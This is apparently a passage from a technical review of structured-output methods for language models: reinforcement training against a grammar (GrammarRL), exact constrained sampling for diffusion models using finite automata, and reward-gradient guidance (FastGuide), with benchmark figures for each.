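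Using only one reward often backfired. With the direct reward alone, the one-billion-parameter model left 24 per cent of the name fields empty when they should have been filled, up from 9 per cent before training. This happened because an empty field is always valid and often likely. With the reverse reward alone, the model left only 2 per cent empty but had a lower F1 score than with the direct reward, probably because it filled some fields with wrong names.

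After training, GrammarRL needs only one greedy pass per answer. In tests with the one-billion-parameter model, the sampling methods used ten particles and so generated about ten times as much text. GrammarRL scored 55.4 on glosses, while sequential Monte Carlo scored 23.6. The two scored the same on names. On abstracts, GrammarRL scored 40.0 and importance sampling scored 44.2. These scores don't show which method is closer to the target distribution, because GrammarRL is trained to produce likely and informative outputs, not to preserve the base model's proportions.

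A developer has to repeat the training whenever the grammar changes. Each run took about 5 to 18 hours on one H100 graphics processor, which is reasonable for a fixed format used for many requests. Retraining would be impractical for an agent whose tools, and therefore schemas, change between requests.

Training can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. GrammarRL confines its changes to a small set of added weights, which a developer can switch off for unrelated requests. The experiments tested each model only on the tasks it was trained for, so they don't show whether leaving the added weights on has side effects. The trained model still needs the mask to guarantee valid output.

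Tuccio and colleagues suggest combining training with sampling by using the trained model as the proposal in sequential Monte Carlo. Better proposals should reduce the number of particles needed.

### Filling positions in any order

Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. They start with a fixed number of blank positions and repeat three steps:

1. Predict a distribution over tokens for every blank, using the tokens already filled in on both sides.
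2. Draw a token for each blank independently.
3. Keep some of the new tokens, usually those the model is most confident about, and make the other positions blank again.

An ordinary grammar mask fails here because it needs a complete prefix. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a mask has to allow a decimal point in either position. But if the model fills both positions independently, it may write "..".

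Suppose the model gives "1" and "." a probability of one half in each position. The valid texts are "11", "1." and ".1", and the model writes the invalid ".." a quarter of the time. To avoid this, the method works backward from the end. After "1", either character completes a valid text, so the chance of success is 1. After ".", only "1" does, so the chance is 0.5. The exact rule gives "1" a probability of 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds, as the first character, and each valid text has a probability of one third.

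This calculation is feasible because the predictions for different positions are independent, although that independence also makes a single prediction crude. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes the trade-off with a text that has to end in "love". If the positions are independent, one can read the probability of that ending directly from the last position, without the huge sum that an ordinary language model requires.

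For longer texts, Dang and Ermon use a finite automaton and, as in Ctrl-G, a table that gives the chance of reaching a valid ending from each state at each position. They draw states and tokens from this table, so every draft is valid.

Drawing the states one after another more than doubled the time per function call, from 24 to 52 seconds. The method therefore draws the middle state first. Given that state, the two halves of the text are independent, so the method can split both again at the same time. This reduced the time to 25 seconds.

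These are their results for Dream, a diffusion model with seven billion parameters, when it always chose the most likely tokens. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Valid without constraint | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 86.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| Function calls in Python format | 36.0 | 22.4 | 69.7 |
| Small Sudoku puzzles | 38.0 | 36.4 | 92.4 |
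| Reaching a number by arithmetic | 53.6 | 53.6 | 100 |
| SQL queries | 72.2 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| Mathematics with symbols | 80.2 | 39.9 | 40.2 |

With random sampling at temperature 1, accuracy on the JSON function calls was 22.3 per cent without the constraint and 69.0 per cent with it.

The constraints differ in how much of the answer they supply. For the arithmetic task, the automaton checks every calculation and requires the final result to equal the target, which guarantees the score of 100 per cent. For Sudoku, it enforces only the format and the digits already given, so the model still has to find a solution. For SQL, 28 per cent of the unconstrained queries were invalid, but making them all valid raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

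The constraint also improves the choice of which tokens to keep. On another set of function calls in Python format, Dream got 56 per cent right without a constraint. Its accuracy rose to 68 per cent when the method drew valid drafts but kept tokens according to the model's original confidence, and to 76 per cent when it recalculated the confidence under the constraint.

Even with the constraint, diffusion models do not outperform ordinary ones. In the Python format, the 69.7 per cent in the table is below the 70.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and the 80.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B, two left-to-right models of similar size.

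The sampling is exact only within each step. After the method keeps some tokens, the model makes new predictions for the remaining blanks, which the earlier step's calculation could not include. The final texts are always valid, but they don't follow the target distribution for the generation as a whole. With a nondeterministic automaton, as for SQL, even a single step is only approximate, because the table counts some texts more than once. The method also doesn't cover context-free grammars. Earlier methods for these grammars draw tokens and reject invalid ones, so they can't guarantee a valid text within a fixed number of attempts.

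Reward models can guide diffusion models too. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) describes methods that temporarily fill all the blanks, score the complete draft with a reward model, and use the gradient to raise the scores of promising tokens at each position. The reward model therefore always scores a complete text, which avoids the problem of scoring an unfinished one. But most of that text is a guess that the diffusion model may replace at the next step.

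Guidance also makes tokens chosen at the same time more likely to conflict. In one example, a model that had to expand "CPA" to "Certified Public Accountant" began correctly without guidance but failed when guidance changed several positions at once. Thaker and colleagues counted pairs of tokens in which choosing one made the other much less likely. They found such pairs for 58 per cent of prompts without guidance and 90 per cent with it.

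They solve this by computing the reward gradient once for a group of positions but filling those positions one at a time, updating the model's predictions after each token. If a token's probability falls too low, the method leaves that position blank for a later step. The method is up to 4.4 times as fast as recomputing everything after each token, and its texts get similar scores from the reward model. Under guidance, the diffusion model therefore again chooses tokens one at a time, though not from left to right.
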